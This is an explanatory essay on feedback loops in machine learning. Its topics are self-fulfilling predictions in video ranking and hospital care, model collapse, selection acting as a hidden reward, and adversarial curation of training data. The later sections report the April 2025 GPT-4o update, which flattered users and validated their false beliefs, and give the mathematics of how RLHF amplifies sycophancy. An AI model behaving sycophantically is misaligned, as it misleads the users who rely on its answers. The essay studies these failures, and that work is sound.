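Suppose engineers train the next model to minimise squared error plus a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. For an item whose average outcome is $m$, training looks for the prediction $a$ that minimises $(a-m)^2 + \delta a^2$. The slope of this expression is zero when $(a - m) + \delta a = 0$, which gives $a = m/(1+\delta)$. With the current model $f_t$ deployed, $m$ equals $\alpha f^* + \beta f_t$, so the next model is

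$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. Retraining converges from any start as long as $\beta$ is smaller in size than $1+\delta$, and it settles at

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*$$

This is the stable signal multiplied by a constant. The first model's errors are gone, and the items are in the right proportion to one another.

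If three videos have signals of 1, 2 and 3, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 3$, the model's influence is three times as strong as the signal's. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit. With $\delta = 6$, each round of retraining shrinks the remaining distance to three-sevenths of its previous size, and the predictions settle at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, even if the first model ranked the videos in reverse. But the penalty makes these predictions too low by a factor of seven, since average watch times at that point are 1.75, 3.5 and 5.25. Hardt accepts this and concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers.

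Where only the ranking matters, engineers can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of adding a penalty. Think of a list of predictions as an arrow with one coordinate per item, so that two lists in the same proportions point the same way. If $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the predictions and the signal, Hardt proves that

$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{t}\tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}$$

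for any positive feedback, however strong, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. If 90% of a click comes from the display ranking and 10% from the item's quality, the factor is 0.9. Predictions that start at right angles to the signal then come within 10 degrees of it after at most 24 rounds, or two years of monthly retraining.

These results hold if the model changes how often each kind of item appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears, so they do not cover a lender that rejects everyone below a cut-off. They also assume that feedback is equally strong for every item, which is not true on a platform that promotes some items more than others.

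### Promotion can reverse a ranking

Hardt also analyzes the case where each item has its own signal $s$ and feedback $\beta$. Without a penalty, an item with feedback between 0 and 1 settles at $s/(1-\beta)$. Suppose video A has a signal of 0.5 hours of watching and feedback of 0.2, while video B has a signal of 0.4 hours but feedback of 0.6, because the platform promotes it. Assume the first model gets both signals exactly right.

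| Model | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| After 1 retraining | 0.600 | 0.640 |
| After 2 | 0.620 | 0.784 |
| After 3 | 0.624 | 0.870 |
| Settled | 0.625 | 1.000 |

One round of retraining turns a correct ranking into a wrong one, and further rounds widen the gap between A and B. By the end, visitors watch A for 0.625 hours and B for 1 hour on average, exactly as the model predicts. A company that checks its predictions against its records will find no error, and it can cite B's watch time to justify promoting B.

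A strong enough penalty would restore the right order. The prediction for A settles at $0.5/(0.8+\delta)$ and the prediction for B at $0.4/(0.4+\delta)$, so A ranks higher once $\delta$ exceeds 1.2. But with $\delta = 2$, the predictions are about 0.18 and 0.17, while the actual averages are 0.54 and 0.50. An engineer who chose the penalty to minimize prediction error would set it to zero and get perfect accuracy with the wrong ranking. Rescaling those predictions would not help, because B would still rank higher.

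### Estimating the feedback from two updates

Hardt's model offers a more direct remedy. If the signal and the feedback stay the same, each change in a prediction is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the change before it. Three successive models, and so two updates, are enough to reveal $\beta$:

$$\beta = (1+\delta)\,\frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}$$

The signal is then $(1+\delta)f_{t+1} - \beta f_t$. In the table, B's prediction rises by 0.24 and then by 0.144, which gives feedback of 0.6 and a signal of $0.64 - 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. The same calculation for A gives feedback of 0.2 and a signal of 0.5. The company can therefore recover the true ranking without waiting for retraining to converge or running an experiment on its users.

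The method fails if the world changes between the two updates. Suppose B becomes more appealing just before the second one, and its signal rises from 0.4 to 0.45. Its prediction then rises by 0.194 instead of 0.144. The formula attributes the whole increase to feedback, so it estimates $\beta$ at 0.81 and the signal at about 0.32, which is below the original 0.4 even though B has improved. Hardt notes that under such drift, the ratio of successive changes isolates the feedback only if one knows something about how the signal and the feedback evolve.

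Pooling the items causes a similar failure. Hardt's version for uniform feedback computes one $\beta$ from all the items together. Applied to A and B with equal weight, it gives 0.54 and returns signals of 0.33 for A and 0.42 for B, again in the wrong order. Calculating $\beta$ separately for each item avoids this, but each item then needs enough data for its changes to stand out from chance variation. Those changes shrink as the loop settles, and at a stable point the formula divides zero by zero. A company therefore has to use the method before the loop settles, or disturb the model first.

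Even a perfect estimate recovers only the part of the recorded outcome that does not depend on the model, and the mathematics does not guarantee that this stable signal is the ground truth. A sensational title may attract viewers wherever the platform places the video, in which case the stable signal includes the title's pull as well as the video's quality. In the flagging service described at the start, reviewers accept an established publisher's word whichever model is running, so their deference is also part of the stable signal. The better a loop removes the model's own influence, the more closely it will follow a bias of this kind.

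### Predictions that come true in hospitals

Medicine gives the clearest examples of accurate predictions that do harm. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. In the example, patients who still get radiotherapy gain nothing from it, and those who no longer get it die sooner.

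The usual test of such a model is its discrimination, often measured by the AUC. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Suppose there are 100 slow-tumour patients and 100 fast-tumour patients. When everyone is treated, 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive six months, and the AUC is 0.60. Once the centre stops treating the fast-tumour patients, only 20 of them survive. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups.

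Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen whenever a centre that used to treat everyone withdraws a helpful treatment from the group with the worse outlook. They also simulated many combinations of group size, baseline risk and treatment effect. Harmful policies with a stable or rising AUC appeared without extreme assumptions, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Beneficial policies with a falling AUC also occurred. If a model directs an effective preventive drug to high-risk patients who previously went without it, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls, so a hospital might withdraw the model even though it was helping patients.

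The change does show up in calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. The centre's model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% of those patients now survive. In the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a model calibrated before deployment can stay calibrated afterwards only if it changed nobody's treatment or if the changes did not affect outcomes. A loss of calibration is therefore a sign that the model is affecting outcomes, for better or worse.

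Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a single deployment, but a self-correcting system would then retrain, which would remove the sign. The new model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours, match the records exactly, and give the centre an even stronger reason to withhold treatment. They note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which would look excellent at this point. They recommend randomised trials that compare outcomes for patients whose clinicians have the model with outcomes for patients whose clinicians don't.

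*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), by Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, concerns real patients, though the predictions came from doctors rather than a model. Patients who remain in a coma after their heart has been restarted often die because doctors and families, expecting severe brain damage, withdraw life support. The death then appears to confirm the prognosis. Unlike the rejected applicants in the lending example, patients who die this way have a recorded outcome, but it always agrees with the prediction.

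The study covered 2,391 comatose patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke up and left hospital alive, and 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The outcome with full treatment was uncertain for the other 1,431. Doctors had withdrawn support from 867 because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, some perhaps after less aggressive care. Thirty-eight international experts reviewed these cases in groups of three or four, with access to brain scans and recordings. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

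In 518 cases, every expert put the chance below 1%. In the other 913, or 63.8%, at least one expert put it at 1% or more, and in 227 of those all of them did. Far fewer cases met a higher threshold. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 203 cases, and all of them did in only 18. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but the timing suggests that some withdrawals came early. Half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological prognosis took place within 76 hours of the arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

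Nobody can check the experts' estimates against what would have happened. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic, and they had learned their trade from the same kind of records. When Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the result, no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. That shows the experts could recognise patients who would do well, but not how accurate they were about the uncertain ones.

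If doctors withdraw life support from patients with certain features, a model trained on their records would learn to predict death from those features, and new records from the same hospital would match its predictions. *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) warns that withdrawal may bias models trained on observational data in this way. A model can also keep making a prediction after the conditions that made it true have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the hypothetical case of a model that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the technology improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's data will not show it, because none of them receives the treatment.

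More data of the same kind would not settle the question for the cardiac arrest patients either. If researchers count every uncertain case as a death, 26% of the patients at the centre had the potential for a good outcome. If they count every uncertain case as a possible recovery, 86% did. Elmer and colleagues consider that range too wide to help a doctor make a prognosis.

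## When a model is retrained on selected outputs

The lenders, hospitals and video sites described so far train their models on records of what people did or what happened to them. A generative model, which produces text or images, can also train on its own outputs. These end up on the web or in a company's logs, and engineers collect some of them to train the next version. Usually someone has selected which outputs to keep. This section first describes loops without selection, because they make its effect easier to see.

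### Training on everything the model produces

Suppose engineers train each version of a model on a random sample of the previous version's outputs. Hardt points out that nothing would change with unlimited data and perfect training, because a model that exactly fits its own outputs is the same model. But real samples are finite. If one answer in a thousand mentions a rare disease, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 answers never mentions it. The next model then has no example to learn from, and nothing in the loop restores the missing content. Over many rounds, rare content gradually drops out while common content survives.

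This is model collapse, and the best-known account of it is a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) summarises its finding that indiscriminate retraining on generated data can cause irreversible defects and make the rarest cases disappear.

Later work showed that the outcome depends on how much real data engineers keep adding. In Hardt's simple version for language models, a share $1-\lambda$ of each round's data is real and the rest comes from the current model, so each round multiplies the model's distance from the real distribution by $\lambda$. With only 10% real data, less than a tenth of the original distance remains after 22 rounds. Progress is far slower if engineers keep all old data in one growing pool, because the pool also keeps the errors of early models. When 10% of each addition is real, the distance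 after $t$ rounds shrinks roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand.

By late 2026, researchers no longer assumed that models trained on generated data generally collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when a model trains on synthetic data alone, but reports that accumulating real data in each generation can reduce it. Researchers still disagree somewhat about how much real data is enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even pipelines that accumulate data avoid collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. According to *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a small proportion of synthetic data did significant damage in some studies, while other studies avoided collapse completely or even found synthetic data useful. Its analysis shows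 that one of the four kinds of error in training and running a common type of image generator is enough by itself to cause drift, even with fresh real data in every round.

A company that watches only for a general drop in quality may also notice the problem late. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes language models trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of a dataset of professional biographies. Differences in how the models treated demographic groups grew well before the usual signs of collapse, even while the models got better at predicting text. *SynthSentry* (2026) mentions a similar gap between fluency and factual accuracy in collapsing language models.

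### How a small bias grows without a selector

Research on bias in these loops predates most research on collapse. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers an image-tagging model whose users post its tags online, where engineers later collect them as training data. In the dataset, photographs of female health workers that give no clue to the person's job might be labelled "nurse" two-thirds of the time and "doctor" one-third. A model that always gives the most likely label will tag every new photograph of this kind "nurse", which makes the dataset more lopsided, while a model that tags a random two-thirds "nurse" and the rest "doctor" will keep the proportions the same.

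Taori and Hashimoto proved a limit on this growth. Let $m$ be the number of new labels from people in each round, $k$ the number from the model, and $\delta$ the most that a round of training adds to the bias in its data. If $\delta$ does not grow as the dataset does, the total bias added over any number of rounds is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model supplies four-fifths of the new labels, the limit is $5\delta$, which is reassuring when $\delta$ is small. In one experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and after 90 rounds the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. The model also became more accurate overall because its dataset was growing.

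The limit gave no protection in a second experiment, where the model labeled the people in photographs of activities such as cooking. For the activities Taori and Hashimoto tracked, about 70% of the original labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so $\delta$ was about 20 points, and the limit of five times $\delta$ covered the whole scale. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time, or 95% when people supplied half of the new labels. Most of the increase therefore came from the first training run, before any feedback. In activities where men predominated, the predictions became more male.

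Zhang and colleagues report that Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) similarly tracked unfairness across generations of models and proposed a corrective they called "algorithmic reparation".

In the nurse example, the bias grows because the software keeps only the most likely answer. Taori and Hashimoto found the same effect in text, using the number of quotation marks as a measure of repetitiveness. Over 13 rounds, the average count per passage rose from 2.5 to 5.7 when the software searched for the most likely continuation, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled at random from the more likely words. Always taking the most likely output is a form of selection, and people also select outputs when they choose the ones they like.

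### Selection works like a reward

Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures for each request, and the user can enlarge one. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers repeatedly retrain a model on outputs chosen this way (*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, 2024).

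Let $r(x)$ be a number for how much the selector likes output $x$. A standard model of choice assumes that, among the candidates on offer, the selector picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. An output whose $r$ is 0.405 higher than another's therefore gets picked 1.5 times as often. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model produces $x$ in round $t$. If the selector chooses among many candidates and the next model learns to reproduce the chosen outputs exactly, then

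$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[e^{r(y)}\big]}$$

The denominator is the same for every output and only keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Each round thus multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$, and $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{r(x)}$ $t$ times:

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

This is also the solution to a different problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings, engineers look for the model that maximises

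$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The second term penalizes the distance between the model's distribution and that of the starting model, $p_0$. Engineers choose its weight $\beta$ partly to stop the model from increasing the reward while everything else gets worse. The best model under this objective has $p(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$. The two results match when $\beta = 1/t$.

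Ten rounds of retraining on chosen outputs are equivalent to training on the selector's reward, $r$, with a penalty weight of 0.1, and a hundred rounds to a weight of 0.01. No engineer has to write down a reward or decide to weaken the penalty. The training software receives only the outputs that people kept, and a company could sincerely describe the process as learning from good examples. The equivalence holds whether the selector is a user who likes flattering answers or an owner who chooses the training text. An output's truth affects the result only through its effect on $r$ or on how likely the first model was to produce that output.

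### A falsehood that people prefer

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question, and gives the false one 10% of the time. People keep the false answer at 1.5 times the rate of the true one, perhaps because it makes a better story. The odds of the false answer start at 1 to 9, and each round of selection and retraining multiplies them by 1.5. Its share rises to 46% after five rounds, 56% after six and 86% after ten. This happens even though nobody lied to the model or altered a record, and people showed only a moderate preference in each round.

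The false answer spreads more slowly if people compare just two answers at a time. With the same preference, it wins 60% of its comparisons with the true answer, but many comparisons are between two identical answers and have no effect. The false answer reaches 43% after ten rounds and needs about 21 rounds to reach the level it reached in ten with many candidates, though the end point is the same.

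If people keep the true answer 1.5 times as often as the false one, the false answer's share drops from 10% to 1.4% in five rounds and to 0.2% in ten. This is the best case for self-correction by selection, and it needs only a selector who recognises the truth a little more often than not. Research by Feng and colleagues (2025), whom Zhang and colleagues cite, supports it, finding that filtering synthetic data through a verifier can prevent collapse even when the generator is imperfect.

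Most selectors will prefer the truth on some questions and not on others, which can make the loop look better than it is. Suppose a model answers ten questions, each wrongly 10% of the time, and selection operates on each question separately. On nine of them, people keep true answers 1.5 times as often as false ones, and on the tenth they favor false answers by the same ratio. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 5.5% in four rounds, so a company that evaluated the system then would report that errors had nearly halved. After that the rate rises, because the nine questions have little error left to remove while the tenth is still getting worse. After ten rounds it is 8.8%, almost all of it from the tenth question, which the model now gets wrong 86% of the time.

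### The loss of variety

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^{r(x)}$ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so a model whose outputs differ widely in reward improves quickly by the selector's standard. As higher-reward outputs become more common, the variance shrinks, and in the long run it falls to zero. The model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

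Several true answers can therefore remain if people like them equally. But selection can only choose among outputs the model produces, so if the first model never gives the true answer, even a fully informed selector cannot keep it.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, dogs and ships. They trained an image generator on the 50,000 training pictures. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new pictures, a simulated selector kept 2,500, and the generator retrained on those. The selector was a separate image classifier with 92.4% accuracy on test pictures.

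In one version, the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane. Within ten rounds, the generator had collapsed towards airplanes, as the theory predicts. Another version used a reward that looked more neutral, the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class frequencies still grew more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A company that filtered for "clear" or "high-quality" outputs could unintentionally change the mix of subjects in the same way.

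People's choices reflect their own biases. Ferbach and colleagues quote a warning from the makers of one image dataset that its raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Engineers used ratings from that dataset to build a filter for a much larger collection of web images. A model trained on the filtered images would move towards those raters' tastes.

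### What fixed outside data can do

When Ferbach and colleagues mixed two real pictures with every selected one, the ten classes stayed roughly equal in number, and the average reward rose at first and then levelled off. Their theorems describe both effects. If the loop starts from the real distribution and adds real data in every round, the average of $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is the reward, stays above its original level by at least a fixed amount, so the drift persists while people keep selecting. The distance from the real distribution also stays bounded if people choose among $K$ candidates and selected outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the data. A service that offers four pictures at a time would therefore need more than 75% real data for that guarantee to hold.

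The two-answer example shows the size of the effect. Let half of each round's data come from the original mix, in which 10% of the answers are false, and half from answers that people kept. If $p$ is the false answer's share, it stops changing when

$$p = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times \frac{1.5\,p}{1 + 0.5\,p}$$

which gives $p = 0.163$. The false answer settles at about 16% instead of taking over. That is much better than 86% and rising, but still worse than the 10% in the model that the company set out to correct.

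The content of the outside data matters as well as the amount. The table compares adding data from the original mix with adding only answers that someone has verified as true.

| Outside data in each round | False answers settle at (original mix) | False answers settle at (checked answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 74% | 70% |
| 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 30% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 16% | 0% |
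| 90% | 10.5% | 0% |

Data from the original mix limit the drift but do not remove it, and they cannot take the error below its starting level. Checked answers can remove the falsehood if they make up enough of the data, because they then displace false answers faster than selection restores them. If people keep the false answer 1.5 times as often as the true one, checked answers must make up a third of the data. If people keep it three times as often, the share rises to two-thirds. The checked answers also have to cover the question at issue, since checked answers about geography would not correct a favoured falsehood about medicine, however many there were.

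Real data may protect a model much less against the effects of selection than against collapse. With unselected outputs, even a small, steady share of real data returns Hardt's model fully to the real distribution. Once people select the outputs, selection keeps shifting the model in the same direction, and the false answer is still at 74% with 10% original data.

### Selectors who disagree or change their minds

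So far, all the selectors have had the same preferences. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, instead assume that one preference determines a share $q$ of the choices and a conflicting preference determines the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model keeps producing outputs that fit each preference, without any real data. When the two preferences barely overlap, the share of outputs that best fit the first preference settles close to $q$.

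This is good for variety, but it makes the model's answers reflect how many selectors prefer each one, much like a vote. If 70% of selectors strongly prefer a false answer and 30% strongly prefer the true one, the false answer's share of the model's outputs will settle near 70%. With a tenfold preference on each side, the two-answer calculation gives 74%. Falahati and colleagues show that in an idealised case the result is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a compromise between parties with different amounts of influence. A fair compromise can be a reasonable aim for the style of a picture, but it has no particular connection with whether a claim is true.

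The minority must also strongly prefer its answer for that answer to survive. If each group favours its own answer by only 1.5 to 1, a 70% majority eliminates the minority's answer. Falahati and colleagues' proof excludes this case because it assumes that each group has little liking for the other's favourites.

People's tastes may also shift as they see more of a model's output. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) include this shift in the feedback loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users choose among the model's outputs, the model retrains, and the users' preferences then move part of the way towards the new model's typical output. Without outside data, almost any output can become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' tastes. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

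If users' tastes stayed fixed, an observer who knew them could predict where the loop would end. If tastes shifted, the end point would depend on the start, and users surveyed at the end would be happy with whatever had won. Their satisfaction would therefore be weak evidence that the model had served the preferences they started with. Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough share of fixed reference data leads the loop to the same end point from any start, so whoever chooses those data has a large influence on where it ends. They also give a method for choosing the cheapest reference data that preserve a required level of variety.

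### When some selectors want to do damage

A company that lets the public select its training data also lets in people with other aims. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a platform that pays users to make bad choices on a competitor's service. Genuine users choose by the reward $r$, while a fraction $\phi$ of the choices come from attackers with a reward $\tilde r$. With many candidates, their update rule implies that the average of $e^{r}$ changes in each round by

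$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r}, e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The variance is never negative, so genuine users can only push the average up. The covariance is positive if attackers tend to like the same outputs as everyone else, and careless or eccentric selectors who share those preferences do little harm. If the covariance is negative enough, the average falls.

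Attackers can succeed even when genuine users far outnumber them. In the two-answer example, suppose that 80% of choices come from people who keep the true answer 1.5 times as often as the false one, and 20% come from a group that keeps the false answer six times as often as the true one. The false answer's share rises from 10% and settles at 44%. The small group has this much influence because it consistently favors the false answer, while most people only mildly prefer the true one.

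Wei and Zhang used CIFAR-10 to test attacks, with simulated users who ranked the ten classes in a fixed order, from airplanes at the top to trucks at the bottom. In each round, the model produced 50,000 pictures and retrained on a selected 25,000. The attacker learned the users' tastes from its own customers and reversed the choice in 20% of the paired comparisons, picking the pairs where a reversal would do the most damage. Without the attack, the model produced more and more airplanes. Under the attack, it produced mostly horses, ships and trucks, the classes that users liked least. Reversing a random 20% did much less harm, although the results varied a lot between runs.

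After one round, pictures scored an average of 6.36 out of 10 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the attack. A model that produced all ten classes equally would score 5.5, so one round of attack was enough to cancel most or all of the benefit of honest selection. Further rounds of the main attack kept lowering the score. The pictures did not get noticeably worse, so a check on image quality would not have detected the change.

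Adding real pictures brought the mix of classes closer to the real one but did not restore what users wanted. Filtering out unusual choices is also risky, as Wei and Zhang note, because it may remove the honest preferences of minority groups. It might also miss their attack, which already includes a penalty for looking unusual. The experiment favours the attacker by assuming that it knows how many of its reversed choices will reach the training data, which a real attacker might have to guess.

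### Models that train on one another's outputs

Many developers collect training data from the web, which includes outputs of other companies' models that other people selected for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues studied two models that learn partly from each other. They proved that if both use enough real data, the pair still converges to a single stable point. The average reward at that point differs from the average with real data alone by at most an amount proportional to the share of generated data. Real data therefore limit the loop's effect but don't remove it, as with one model.

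More human selection can then make a model worse by its own users' standards. Zhang and colleagues trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for simulated users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool colours. Each round used 8,000 pictures per model, half real and half selected. The researchers then gave the warm model 2,000 more selected pictures per round, which raised the selected share from 50% to 60%, and compared the average rewards after 54 rounds. They repeated this in six settings that differed only in how much of each model's generated data came from the other.

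The additional selection raised the warm model's reward in the four settings where at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a fifth setting where the share was higher. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the conflict between the two sets of preferences. Part of the additional material came from a model that had learned to make cool pictures, and even careful selection can only pick the warmest of those. The 2,000 pictures also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%. In the sixth setting, the models took 70% and 80% of their generated data from each other. Neither scored well, and more selection made little difference.

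Selection on one service can also affect another service that does not control it. When all the selected pictures used to retrain the cool model came from the warm model, the cool model's output turned warm. Stronger selection by the warm model's users lowered the cool model's reward further.

Zhang and colleagues also give an algebraic example in which selection pushes a caption-writing model in a helpful direction, but the response of a linked image model reverses the effect. This example is weaker evidence than the colour experiment because, with the numbers used, some errors grow by about 64% each time they pass through both models, so repeated retraining would never reach the stable point that the calculation describes. The colour experiment is also limited, because its rewards were easiest to maximise with almost blank pictures of a single colour, and many outputs ended up that way.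 The researchers treat it as a stress test. It disproves the assumption that more selection always helps, but it does not show how often more selection backfires in practice.

An ordinary evaluation, which tests a model only on its own task, may not reveal such an influence. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used two small language models, one for summarising long articles and one for rewording short texts, and trained each only on material from the other. The models' scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their behaviour shifted clearly on the other model's kind of text.

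## When user approval or engagement decides what counts as better

Chatbot companies get much of their feedback from users, who rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down and either continue the conversation or leave. Training on these signals works like retraining on outputs that people chose to keep, because it moves the model towards whatever earns approval. Whether the answers also become more accurate depends on what users approve of and what they can check.

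### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear.

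During training, OpenAI scores the model's responses with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen even if nobody alters the primary signal. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering reply, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight in the total reward, the correction scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, the correction scores 0.2 points lower, and training favours the flattering reply.

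Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model's answers to a prepared set of prompts, and A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. Both generally looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch because the users who tried the model had liked it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

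*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In the A/B tests, users preferred this version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately. The company went back to its March version, although chief executive Sam Altman had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. It did not want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

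### Which checks shared the blind spot

The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just added the same kind of signal to training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass, and passing was little evidence that it deserved the approval.

The offline tests covered maths, coding, general chat and other abilities, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. Only the expert testers judged the model's behaviour without relying on users' approval, and there was no agreed way for their unease to count as grounds for stopping a release.

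The public complaints also came from users, but they were about how the chatbot behaved in general. The thumbs ratings did not capture this because users rated one reply at a time, as they read it.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people tire of flattery, but not if a user never discovers that a belief is false. The withdrawn version had already done well on daily return, a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. In its second statement, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to be willing to block a release on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. These steps address the gap more directly because they do not depend on user approval.

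OpenAI still had a commercial reason to favour user approval. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that GPT-4o's safer replacement was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### When optimisation increases a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out exactly when training for a reward makes a behaviour more common. Let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to a certain prompt, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Let $\tau$ be the optimisation pressure, which is higher when training puts more weight on reward and less on staying close to the starting model. Ideal training then produces

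$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{\tau r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\tau r}\big]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the starting model's answers. This is the same formula as for repeated selection, with $\tau$ in place of the number of rounds.

Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour in question, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, and 0 if it does not. The average of $g$ after training is $\mathbb{E}_0[g\,e^{\tau r}]/\mathbb{E}_0[e^{\tau r}]$. Subtracting the starting average, $\mathbb{E}_0[g]$, gives

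$$\mathbb{E}_\tau[g] - \mathbb{E}_0[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_0\big(g,\, e^{\tau r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\tau r}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so training increases a behaviour exactly when the covariance in the numerator is positive. This happens when, among the starting model's own answers, those with the behaviour have a higher $e^{\tau r}$ on average than those without it.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change is also equal to

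$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that show the behaviour, $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\tau r}$ over those answers, and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. A model that almost never denies a fact, whatever the user says, is therefore hard to shift toward denying it.

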